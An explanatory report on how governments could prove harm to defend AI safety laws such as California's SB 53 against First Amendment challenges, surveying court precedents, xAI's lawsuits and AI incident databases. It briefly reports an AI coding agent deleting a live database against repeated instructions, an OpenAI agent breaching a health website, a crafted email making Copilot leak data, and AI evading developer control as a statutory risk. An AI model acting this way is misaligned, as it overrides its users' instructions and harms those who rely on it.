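# AI Incidents and Developers' Own Capability Findings as Evidence for AI Safety Rules

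## What a government must prove when an AI safety rule burdens speech

AI safety rules are laws that require developers of powerful AI systems to look for dangers in their models and to disclose or act on what they find. California enacted one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose comparable duties. One way for a company to challenge such a law in court is to argue that it violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". If the court agrees that the law burdens speech, the government must justify the burden, usually with evidence that the danger the law addresses is real. Because these laws aim to prevent catastrophes before the first one occurs, the government has to rely largely on smaller accidents, near misses, and what developers have published about their own models' abilities.

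### How a safety rule comes to burden speech

Disclosure duties raise the issue most directly because they make a company say something it might prefer not to say, or to say differently. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) states that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. California's SB 53 contains several disclosure duties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They fall mainly on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments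 and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from their internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Opponents of rules that restrain the models themselves can also argue that computer code or a model's output is speech. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, argued that a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, are a form of code and therefore speech. The bill would have required a developer either to certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling mass-casualty biological weapons, or to take precautions against their use.

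That claim goes back to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which the author of an encryption program called Snuffle objected to needing a government licence to publish it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that the trial court treated the program as speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, declined to say the same of object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine and communicates nothing to a person. The case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write but probably not weights.

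Scholars disagree about whose speech, if anyone's, an AI model's output is. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute it to the model's programmers and Cass Sunstein attributes it to its users, while Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think existing law does not rule out speech rights for the AI itself. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* surveys these positions and rejects all of them. Salib argues that developers build a general model to be able to produce almost anything, including opinions that neither they nor the user has ever held, so its output no more expresses their thoughts than a child's remarks express her parents'. He also argues that the AI has no constitutional rights of its own, and that because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, the company that owns the model has no speech rights in the output either.

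Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), whose writers disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, extends the argument to model weights, which no human writes or can read. It argues that the bill restricted the release of weights because of what they do, just as a ban on open fires in a dry year addresses the fire risk and is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies.

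These arguments are strongest against the broad claim that any limit on a model is censorship. They are much less useful for defending a disclosure law, because a published risk assessment is a company's own statement, and the First Amendment covers it however strange machine output may be. Salib also thinks machine output has some protection, because people have an interest in hearing it and use it as a tool for composing their own speech. He expects courts to apply an intermediate test to laws that burden the use of such a tool.

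Civil-liberties groups disagree on the question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, testimony to Kentucky legislators for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), Coleman (2026) argues that AI is an expressive tool like earlier ones. On this view, the Constitution protects people who design or use AI to communicate just as it protects other speakers, and mandatory labels, warnings and disclosures run a substantial risk of failing in court. Coleman wants lawmakers to start from existing law on fraud, defamation and consumer protection, and amend it narrowly where they can prove the need. The Knight First Amendment Institute takes a different position on disclosure, arguing in a brief that courts should apply a relaxed standard of review to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate.

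### The tests, and the proof that each demands

How much a government must prove depends on which test the court chooses. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the tests for laws that compel speech. Mark and Scher describe the stricter test for prior restraints, which are rules that stop publication in advance. The table lists the tests from hardest to easiest for the government to meet.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
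|---|---|---|
| Classic prior restraint | Rules that stop publication in advance, such as a scheme to classify AI research | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety |
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that target what a speaker says, or dictate it | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws aimed at conduct or tools that burden speech incidentally | An important interest, a real harm, and no more burden on speech than the law needs |
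| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising; a form of intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without reaching further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled facts about a product or service | That the required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome |

Under the *Zauderer* standard, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, a government needs little evidence of harm, because the required statement only has to be reasonably connected to the state's purpose. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that the harm exists and that the law will help reduce it, and the Supreme Court has held that speculation is not enough. Under strict scrutiny, the government must also show that a less restrictive law would not work, and laws rarely survive this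 test. A scheme to classify AI research would need the strongest proof, because the threat would have to be immediate as well as grave. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme for releasing models to fare better, because courts judge administrative licensing largely by its procedural safeguards.

It has become hard to predict which test courts will apply to a disclosure law. In 2018, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, but courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about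 the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a warning controversial, a required statement about AI catastrophe would be easy to challenge. Evidence of danger would then affect both which test applies and whether the law passes it.

The closest ruling to a case on an AI risk-assessment law concerns climate disclosure. On 9 November 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which business groups challenged two California statutes. SB 253 makes large companies report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 would make them publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The WilmerHale note *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated figures for a company's own emissions, and for emissions from the energy it buys, as factual commercial speech. The court applied intermediate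 scrutiny and credited studies estimating that such reporting cuts emissions by about 7% to 8%.

The rest of California's case went badly. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes where the proof ran out:

- California also claimed an interest in preventing misleading speech. The court found nothing in the record to show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead anyone.
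- For emissions by suppliers and other third parties the court applied strict scrutiny, and the state had submitted no relevant evidence that reporting them reduces emissions.
- SB 261 failed strict scrutiny too. The court saw its reports as predictions about uncertain conditions and value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework that the state prescribed.

A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment under SB 53 resembles an SB 261 report in that both are forecasts on a disputed subject. California could answer that the assessment concerns the developer's own product, that the developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, and that the results of tests it has already run are facts, much as measured emissions are. A court might well accept these arguments for the test results and reject them for the forecasts, just as the Ninth Circuit split SB 253. If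 a state persuades the court that a disclosure is factual commercial speech, a few studies showing a modest benefit may be enough. Otherwise, it must show that voluntary disclosure or some other milder measure would not be enough.

### Who carries the burden, and with what evidence

Under either heightened test, the government has to justify the law. In March 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law on training-data summaries, a federal trial judge wrote that under *Central Hudson* "the State must establish" that its law directly advances a substantial interest (order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI still lost its request for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case goes on, because a challenger who wants one has to show that it will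 probably win.

But thin evidence can hurt a government even at an early hearing. *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* was also a preliminary ruling, and the gaps in California's evidence counted against the state. Both sides can try again at trial, where the court decides on fuller evidence.

One of the two sources of that proof is the legislative record, the findings, hearings, reports and studies before the legislature when it passed the law. Lawmakers may consult any source and need not cross-examine witnesses. SB 53's record includes legislative testimony and a June 2025 report by a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as an effort to carry out that report's recommendations. The statute's findings cautiously state that "there is concern that" advanced systems could have capabilities posing catastrophic risks,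 including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they name no event in which these have occurred. They also note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. This helps to show that the duty to publish them is bearable, but it also lets opponents ask why the state needs to compel it.

The other source is evidence that the parties gather for the lawsuit. It must satisfy the rules of evidence, including limits on hearsay, and the other side can question expert witnesses. It can include material that legislatures can seldom get, because each party can demand the other's internal documents and the state can offer events and test results from after the law passed. Newer evidence matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a record that closed in September 2025 describes models that developers have since replaced several times.

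### What counts as evidence of danger

A court will use the words for dangerous events more precisely than people usually do. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused much less harm or none. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, even if nothing has happened yet. A dangerous-capability finding is a developer's published conclusion that its model can or may be able to seriously help someone cause grave harm.

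Suppose an AI agent has access to the controls of a town's water plant. That access is a hazard. If the agent shuts off the disinfection, the event is a near miss if an operator notices within minutes and an incident if people fall ill. An earlier report by the developer that the model could disable such plants without human help would be a dangerous-capability finding.

Such an incident could be serious and still fall far below what SB 53 addresses. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. These are the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, and more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the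 following:

- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engage, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that a model causes together with other software without materially contributing to it.

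Ten thousand small frauds that add up to a billion dollars are not a single incident. A billion-dollar theft in which a human gang directs a model through every step appears to fall outside the clause on cyberattacks and crimes, because the model acted under supervision. Events like these are either sub-catastrophic incidents or outside the definition, and a state that offers them as proof must explain how they relate to the risk named in the law.

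Any piece of evidence therefore has to show that the harm is real, that it is of the severity the law addresses, and that the thing the law regulates caused it. It also has to come from a reliable source.

Intermediate scrutiny requires a government to show that the harm is real, and an incident is better evidence of that than a forecast. Incidents tend to be weak evidence of severity, since an event can be well documented and still be thousands of times smaller than the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Proving causation takes more than showing that an AI was involved. Someone who plans a poisoning with a chatbot's help may have learned only what a library could have supplied, and SB 53's exclusion for public information makes that a legal point as well as a factual one. Reliability depends on who produced the evidence and why. A newspaper report may rest on one party's account, and a developer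 writing about its own model has the best access to the facts but also a commercial interest in how they look. A government will usually need several kinds of evidence together, because evidence that is strong on one of these questions can be weak on another.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the proof of harm behind SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports a November suit against five AI companies, but that suit seeks to halt development and does not challenge a safety law. The most relevant pending case is xAI's appeal over training-data summaries, which the Ninth Circuit heard on 18 November and had not decided ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*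 reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine all three frontier laws, because it might make strict scrutiny the test for AI disclosures generally. Even a broad ruling would not address whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or what would prove it, because California defends the training-data law as a way to help consumers choose between products.

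## How courts have weighed incidents and past conduct in speech cases

No court has yet ruled on the proof of harm behind a frontier AI law, so the best guide is a series of Supreme Court decisions on other subjects, from accountants' telephone calls to TikTok, that depended largely on what had already gone wrong. Governments lost some of these cases because they could not point to enough real events. They won others with a modest number of complaints, and in two cases the Court let Congress act against a harm greater than any Congress could document.

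### Records that failed

Courts usually take the rule on proving harm from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). Florida's Board of Accountancy barred certified public accountants from approaching potential clients in person or by telephone without an invitation. Scott Fane, who had built a practice in New Jersey by calling business executives, sued. Applying intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, the Court agreed that Florida had substantial interests in preventing fraud, protecting privacy and keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit. But Florida also had to show "that the harms it recites are real" and that the ban would materially reduce them.

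Florida's main evidence was an affidavit from a former chairman of the Board, who reasoned that an accountant who solicits clients must need the business and so may bend the rules. The Court called this a series of conclusory statements. It found no supporting studies or anecdotes from Florida or any other state, even though 21 states placed no specific restriction on solicitation by accountants. If solicitation corrupted auditors, evidence of it should have appeared in those states. The Board also cited a 1981 report by the accountants' own professional body, but the report weakened its case because the committee that wrote it knew of no data supporting the Board's theory. Other literature suggested that auditors lose their independence mainly by depending too long on an existing client.

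The Board then made an argument similar to the one for AI safety laws. It said that private meetings are hard to monitor, so the state had to prevent the harm by banning solicitation altogether. The Court had accepted a preventive rule for lawyers in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar* (1978), where a lawyer had approached a young accident victim in person. The Court refused to extend that reasoning to accountants calling on experienced executives, and it held that even a preventive rule must address "what is in fact a serious problem". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the only dissenter, argued that a reasonable legislator could believe that nobody can identify the harmful approaches in advance.

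A government can also lose when it has evidence of some incidents, particularly under a stricter test. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned signal bleed, the fragments of picture and sound that leaked into homes even though cable operators scrambled sexually explicit channels. A federal law made operators block these channels completely or confine them to late-night hours. Because the law singled out speech by its content, the Court applied strict scrutiny. The government estimated that bleed could reach the homes of some 29 million children, but it had done no field survey of how many received a recognisable picture. Its evidence that children had seen one consisted mainly of a handful of complaints over about 16 years. The Court reasoned that if millions of children were watching, many more people would have complained, and it asked for "more than anecdote and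 supposition". The government also had not shown that a milder existing rule, which required operators to block a channel for any household that asked, would fail if more households knew about it.

*Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) concerned a federal law that let a campaign use no more than $250,000 of the donations it received after an election to repay the candidate's personal loans. Senator Ted Cruz lent his campaign $260,000 to challenge the limit. The government argued that such donations invite corruption because they go to the winning candidate personally, and it cited press reports, a poll, an academic study of legislators' votes and statements by members of Congress. The Court held that none of this showed donors trading money for official acts. The government could not "identify a single case of quid pro quo corruption in this context", although most states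 had no such limit. The Court did not decide whether strict scrutiny or the less demanding test for contribution limits applied, because it thought the government's evidence failed both.

### Modest records that were enough

Two years after losing to Fane, Florida won with a narrower rule and a thicker file. The state bar had forbidden personal injury lawyers to send letters to accident victims or their relatives for 30 days after an accident. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the justices again applied *Central Hudson* and upheld the rule by five votes to four. The bar had submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study:

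- Lawyers in Florida were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year, 40% of them to accident victims or their survivors.
- In a survey of the public, 54% said that contacting people about an accident violated their privacy.
- Among people who had received such letters, 27% said that they thought less of the legal profession and the courts as a result.
- Newspaper editorials and pages of complaints described particular letters, including one that reached a family on the day of a funeral.

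The bar's evidence was not impressive as social science. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had written *Edenfield*, complained in dissent that the bar had supplied no copies of the surveys and little information about how it chose respondents. O'Connor, now writing for the majority, replied that the Court does not require data to come with "a surfeit of background information", and that earlier litigants had justified speech restrictions with studies and anecdotes from other places. The challengers had also barely contested the evidence, asserting only that the rule lacked a factual basis. The Court contrasted the case with *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), in which Kentucky had banned all targeted letters and offered no evidence that any had done harm.

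The evidence also suited the harm unusually well, because Florida wanted to prevent distress and a loss of respect for lawyers, and researchers can measure both by asking people how they feel. An AI safety law aims to prevent deaths and destruction, so a survey showing that the public fears AI would not support the law in the same way.

Missouri had even less evidence in *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), and it also won. The state capped campaign contributions at $275 to $1,075, depending on the office. The Court applied the test for contribution limits, which is easier to meet than strict scrutiny and asks whether a law is closely drawn to serve a sufficiently important interest. Missouri kept no legislative history. Its evidence was mostly an affidavit from a state senator, who said that large contributions could buy votes, and newspaper reports of contributions that looked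 improper, such as $20,000 to the state treasurer's campaign from a bank that then received much of the state's business. The Court also noted that 74% of voters had approved contribution limits in a referendum.

This evidence did not prove that anyone in Missouri had sold a vote. The Court said the amount of evidence a government needs will "vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised". People had long worried about large donations, and the Court had already accepted the danger in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It added that Missouri might have needed more evidence if the challengers had produced serious evidence of their own.

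This sliding scale makes an AI safety law harder for a state to defend. Preventing a catastrophe caused by an AI model is about as novel a justification as a court is likely to see, so the state would need more evidence than Missouri did. It could make the claim less novel by pointing out that terrorists have already used chemical weapons and hackers have shut down hospitals and pipelines. The state would then need evidence for the new part of the claim, that AI models make such acts easier or carry them out unsupervised.

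### Forecasts that went beyond past events

The U.S. Supreme Court has twice upheld a law based on a government's prediction, first in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), often called *Turner II*. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that the companies would otherwise drop these competitors and that the stations would then decline, leaving households without cable with less to watch. In 1994 the Court ruled that intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back for more evidence. The trial court then spent 18 months assembling a record of tens of thousands of pages, drawn from three years of congressional hearings, expert submissions, sworn testimony and the cable industry's own documents.

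Even so, the record of past events was incomplete. In a 1988 survey by the Federal Communications Commission, 280 of the 912 stations that replied said that cable systems had dropped or refused them. Even if no other stations were affected, that was about a fifth of all the stations in the country. There was much less evidence that such stations were going out of business, and the challengers could point out that the number of broadcast stations had been growing. The Supreme Court nevertheless found substantial evidence of a real threat to local broadcasting and upheld the law by five votes to four. Kennedy wrote that Congress is "under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs". In his view, a court reviewing a prediction should ask whether Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and need not decide whether the prediction was right.

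In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court went further. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, partly because China's government could use it to collect data on some 170 million American users. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on the app. The government did not show publicly that China had ever obtained American users' data through ByteDance. It relied on Chinese laws that require companies to assist the state's intelligence work, the quantity of data TikTok collects, and China's long effort to amass data on Americans by other means. The Court thought it reasonable to infer that China might also use TikTok to collect such data. It did not use the classified evidence the government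 had filed.

Legislatures have much less room to rely on predictions under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors. It conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that *Turner* allowed its legislature to make a predictive judgment from competing studies. The Court answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A law based on a prediction can still survive strict scrutiny. Before the Supreme Court took the TikTok case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law at issue while assuming that strict scrutiny applied.

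### Why the results differ

The choice of test explains only part of this pattern, since Florida lost *Edenfield* and won *Florida Bar* under the same test. Which justice wrote the opinion does not fully explain it either, because Kennedy wrote both the demanding opinion in *Edenfield* and the tolerant one in *Turner II*.

A better explanation begins with how much opportunity the harm had already had to appear. Accountants were soliciting freely in 21 states, most states let campaigns repay loans from any donation, and scrambled channels had been leaking for 16 years. In each case the activity was common and nothing comparable restrained it, yet the government could show little or no harm. The courts treated that lack of evidence as evidence against the law. In the TikTok case a lack of evidence meant less, because a state that obtains data through a company it controls will try to keep that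 secret.

An AI developer could use this reasoning against SB 53, because more than a billion people use AI and nobody has documented a catastrophe of the kind the statute defines. The state's best reply is that most of that experience comes from weaker models than those now on sale. *Edenfield* gives no guidance on this point, because it concerned accountants, whose ability to persuade clients was not increasing rapidly.

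A few incidents tend to be enough when they are the harm the law targets, the law is narrow, and the challenger offers nothing to contradict them. *Florida Bar* met all three conditions, and the 30-day limit mattered a good deal to the majority. *Playboy* met the first, since the complaints concerned children seeing explicit images, but the law restricted adults' access to lawful speech nationwide for most of the day. The Court weighed the few complaints against the size of that burden.

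Courts have accepted the government's forecasts when it could say who would cause the larger harm, why and how. Cable operators had a commercial reason to drop their competitors and had already begun. China had an intelligence reason to collect Americans' data, had done so elsewhere, and had legal power over ByteDance. The earlier events were either first steps in the same process or previous acts by the same party. A few events in which an AI model did part of what the state fears, such as carrying out stages of a cyberattack with little supervision, would support such a forecast much better than a long list of miscellaneous AI failures, which would give it little support.

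Congress made both of these forecasts, and in the TikTok case it acted on national security, where judges are most reluctant to second-guess the other branches. A state legislature that predicts a biological attack to justify an AI law cannot count on the same deference. But most of the laws in these cases stopped people from speaking or limited when and how they could. A duty to publish a risk assessment leaves a company free to say everything it said before, so a court that weighs the evidence against the burden might accept less evidence for it.

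### xAI's challenges to California and Minnesota

The AI cases decided so far have not tested any of this directly. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction against California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, in a ruling that depended mostly on which legal test applied. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He seemed inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because he doubted that *Zauderer* reached beyond misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" as the case developed.

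No one had to prove an accident or an injury, but one of Bernal's rulings affects how lawyers can use a legislative record. xAI had quoted an analysis prepared for the state senate to argue that the law's real aim was to root out bias. Bernal gave the passage little weight because it reported a supporter's testimony, and the same view appeared neither in the statute nor in any legislator's statements. That reasoning helped California in this case, but applied evenly, it would also stop a state from treating an advocate's warning about catastrophe as a legislative finding.

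xAI's own vagueness hurt it as well. It argued that its datasets were trade secrets, and according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge accepted that datasets could be, but found xAI's description of them too general to support a ruling in its favour. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on xAI's appeal by late November 2026, so the law remains in force.

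Minnesota has a very large number of incidents to cite in support of its ban on AI nudification. House File 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let users create realistic images showing an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original picture did not. Civil penalties run up to $500,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits and generates pictures, sued on 27 July, arguing that the law was an overbroad restriction on the content of speech.

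The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes the evidence presented to legislators in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). At a hearing in February, three women told legislators that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One had missed two months of work and gone into debt. RAINN, which works against sexual violence, gave legislators figures from a study of the first 11 days after a large social media site released a one-click image editor. The Attorney General's Office identifies the editor as Grok. The study estimated that users made about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in that time, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them were of children.

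The estimate is limited as proof because the statute does not necessarily forbid every "sexualised" image, and the 11 days cover only the feature's launch. xAI says the tool now has "rigorous protections" against making such pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

Minnesota found firmer numbers in xAI's own complaint, which said that in 2026 alone the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed or accompanied its efforts. xAI gave these figures to show that it punishes misuse, but the state cited them as a measure of the problem. xAI also conceded that the state had a legitimate interest in preventing people from spreading artificial nude images of others without their consent.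 The company disputes the law's reach, giving the example of a satirical picture of a shirtless politician, and argues that existing laws against distributing nonconsensual nude images, including the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, would burden less speech.

The Attorney General's Office also used the incidents to answer that argument. The images had multiplied while those other laws were in force, so it argued that the milder measures had already failed. A state defending a frontier AI law could make the same argument about voluntary safety frameworks if it could show serious incidents at companies that had adopted them. Without such evidence, the state could lose, as the government did in *Playboy*, partly because it could not prove that blocking channels on request would fail.

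Minnesota also complained that xAI had supported its motion with only one declaration and one policy document, and had offered no figures for the lawful pictures the ban would prevent. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A state that asks a court to trust its forecast of a national danger may therefore face opposition from the federal government.

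Judge Donovan Frank did not have to decide whether the evidence was enough when he ruled on xAI's requests to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban. On 31 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused xAI a temporary restraining order because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because the same delay suggested that xAI faced no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He also referred to the technology's "undisputed harm", but "undisputed" means that xAI did not contest the point. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*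 notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted an injunction that suspends the law while the appeal continues. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges who grant such an order normally consider the challenger's chance of success, so the panel may have doubts about the law itself. It may equally have disagreed with Frank about the delay, which MPR News reports that xAI disputed in its appeal. The order does not reveal which, and the court does not appear to have issued any further ruling by early December.

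## Public databases of AI incidents

Florida lost *Edenfield* partly because it had no anecdotes of the harm it feared. A state defending an AI safety law would not have that problem, because public databases list thousands of events in which people say an AI system did harm. But the databases' founders wanted to help engineers and policymakers learn from failures, and most entries come from the news. The databases are good evidence that particular kinds of harm occur, and much weaker evidence of how common or severe those harms are, or what causes them.

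### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation, where investigators publish their findings on accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report, and editors decide whether it belongs. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The database therefore includes near misses. For alleged harms, contributors need only a "plausible argument" that the harm happened, not proof, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). But an event must have taken place. When researchers showed that small changes to a street sign could fool machine-learning software, the editors classed this as an "issue", roughly what this field calls a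 hazard, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 members, runs a much larger monitor that sorts events automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles support. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles and looks for duplicates among the ten most similar entries. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries,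 so a long-running story can count more than once.

The OECD calls an event an AI incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard if the system could plausibly lead to one of these. Courts would find that distinction useful, but the categories are very broad. The November 2026 incidents in the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, include Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as it outsources work and adopts AI, and the accidental deletion by Anthropic's Claude of a law professor's lecture notes, which he recovered. One hazard is a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The same list includes a breach of an Australian health department's website by an OpenAI agent, which is much closer to what frontier AI laws address. The monitor's total counts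 all these entries equally.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, and collects no events of its own.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) cover a narrower field, mainly AI agents, which act through tools such as email accounts and command lines. They include an event only if they can retrieve a source and quote the passage that establishes it. They began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Unlike most collections, theirs separates harm that a real party suffered from a capability that was only demonstrated. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot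 leak data, which counts as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer.

| Database | What it collects | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports of alleged harm or near harm | Human editors | Entry numbers up to 1677 by September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News events, sorted into incidents and hazards | Language models | About 18,935 in November 2026 |
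| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's entries, with severity grades | A language model | 1,600 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures about AI agents, including researchers' demonstrations | One curator and a second reviewer | 487, up to September 2026 |

### Why the totals rise

The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. Stanford's annual AI Index, as quoted by the security blog RockCyber, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, and 362 in 2025. The database's editors are also adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next two quarters had 108 and 109, and the roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148 (Atherton, 2026).

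Some of that growth reflects where the editors looked. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Others concern events that are years old, such as an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a place or at a company.

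Even if the editors never changed their habits, the number of entries would depend on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. The total is roughly the product of these three quantities, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates.

A change in the number of database entries can be a misleading measure of how dangerous an AI tool is. In an invented example, people use a tool a billion times in one year, it does harm once in every million uses, and one harm in ten reaches the database. That makes 1,000 harms and 100 entries. The next year, people use the tool two billion times, growing press interest raises the share of harms that reach the database to 15%, and the database gains 200 entries. Those entries represent about 1,333 harms, so although entries have doubled,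 the number of harms has risen by a third and the rate per use has fallen by a third. If press interest had instead faded, so that only 5% of harms reached the database, the same 200 entries would represent 4,000 harms, and the rate per use would have doubled.

Researchers seldom know the figures needed for this calculation. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This could mean that AI is becoming safer, or only that journalists have more AI topics to cover.

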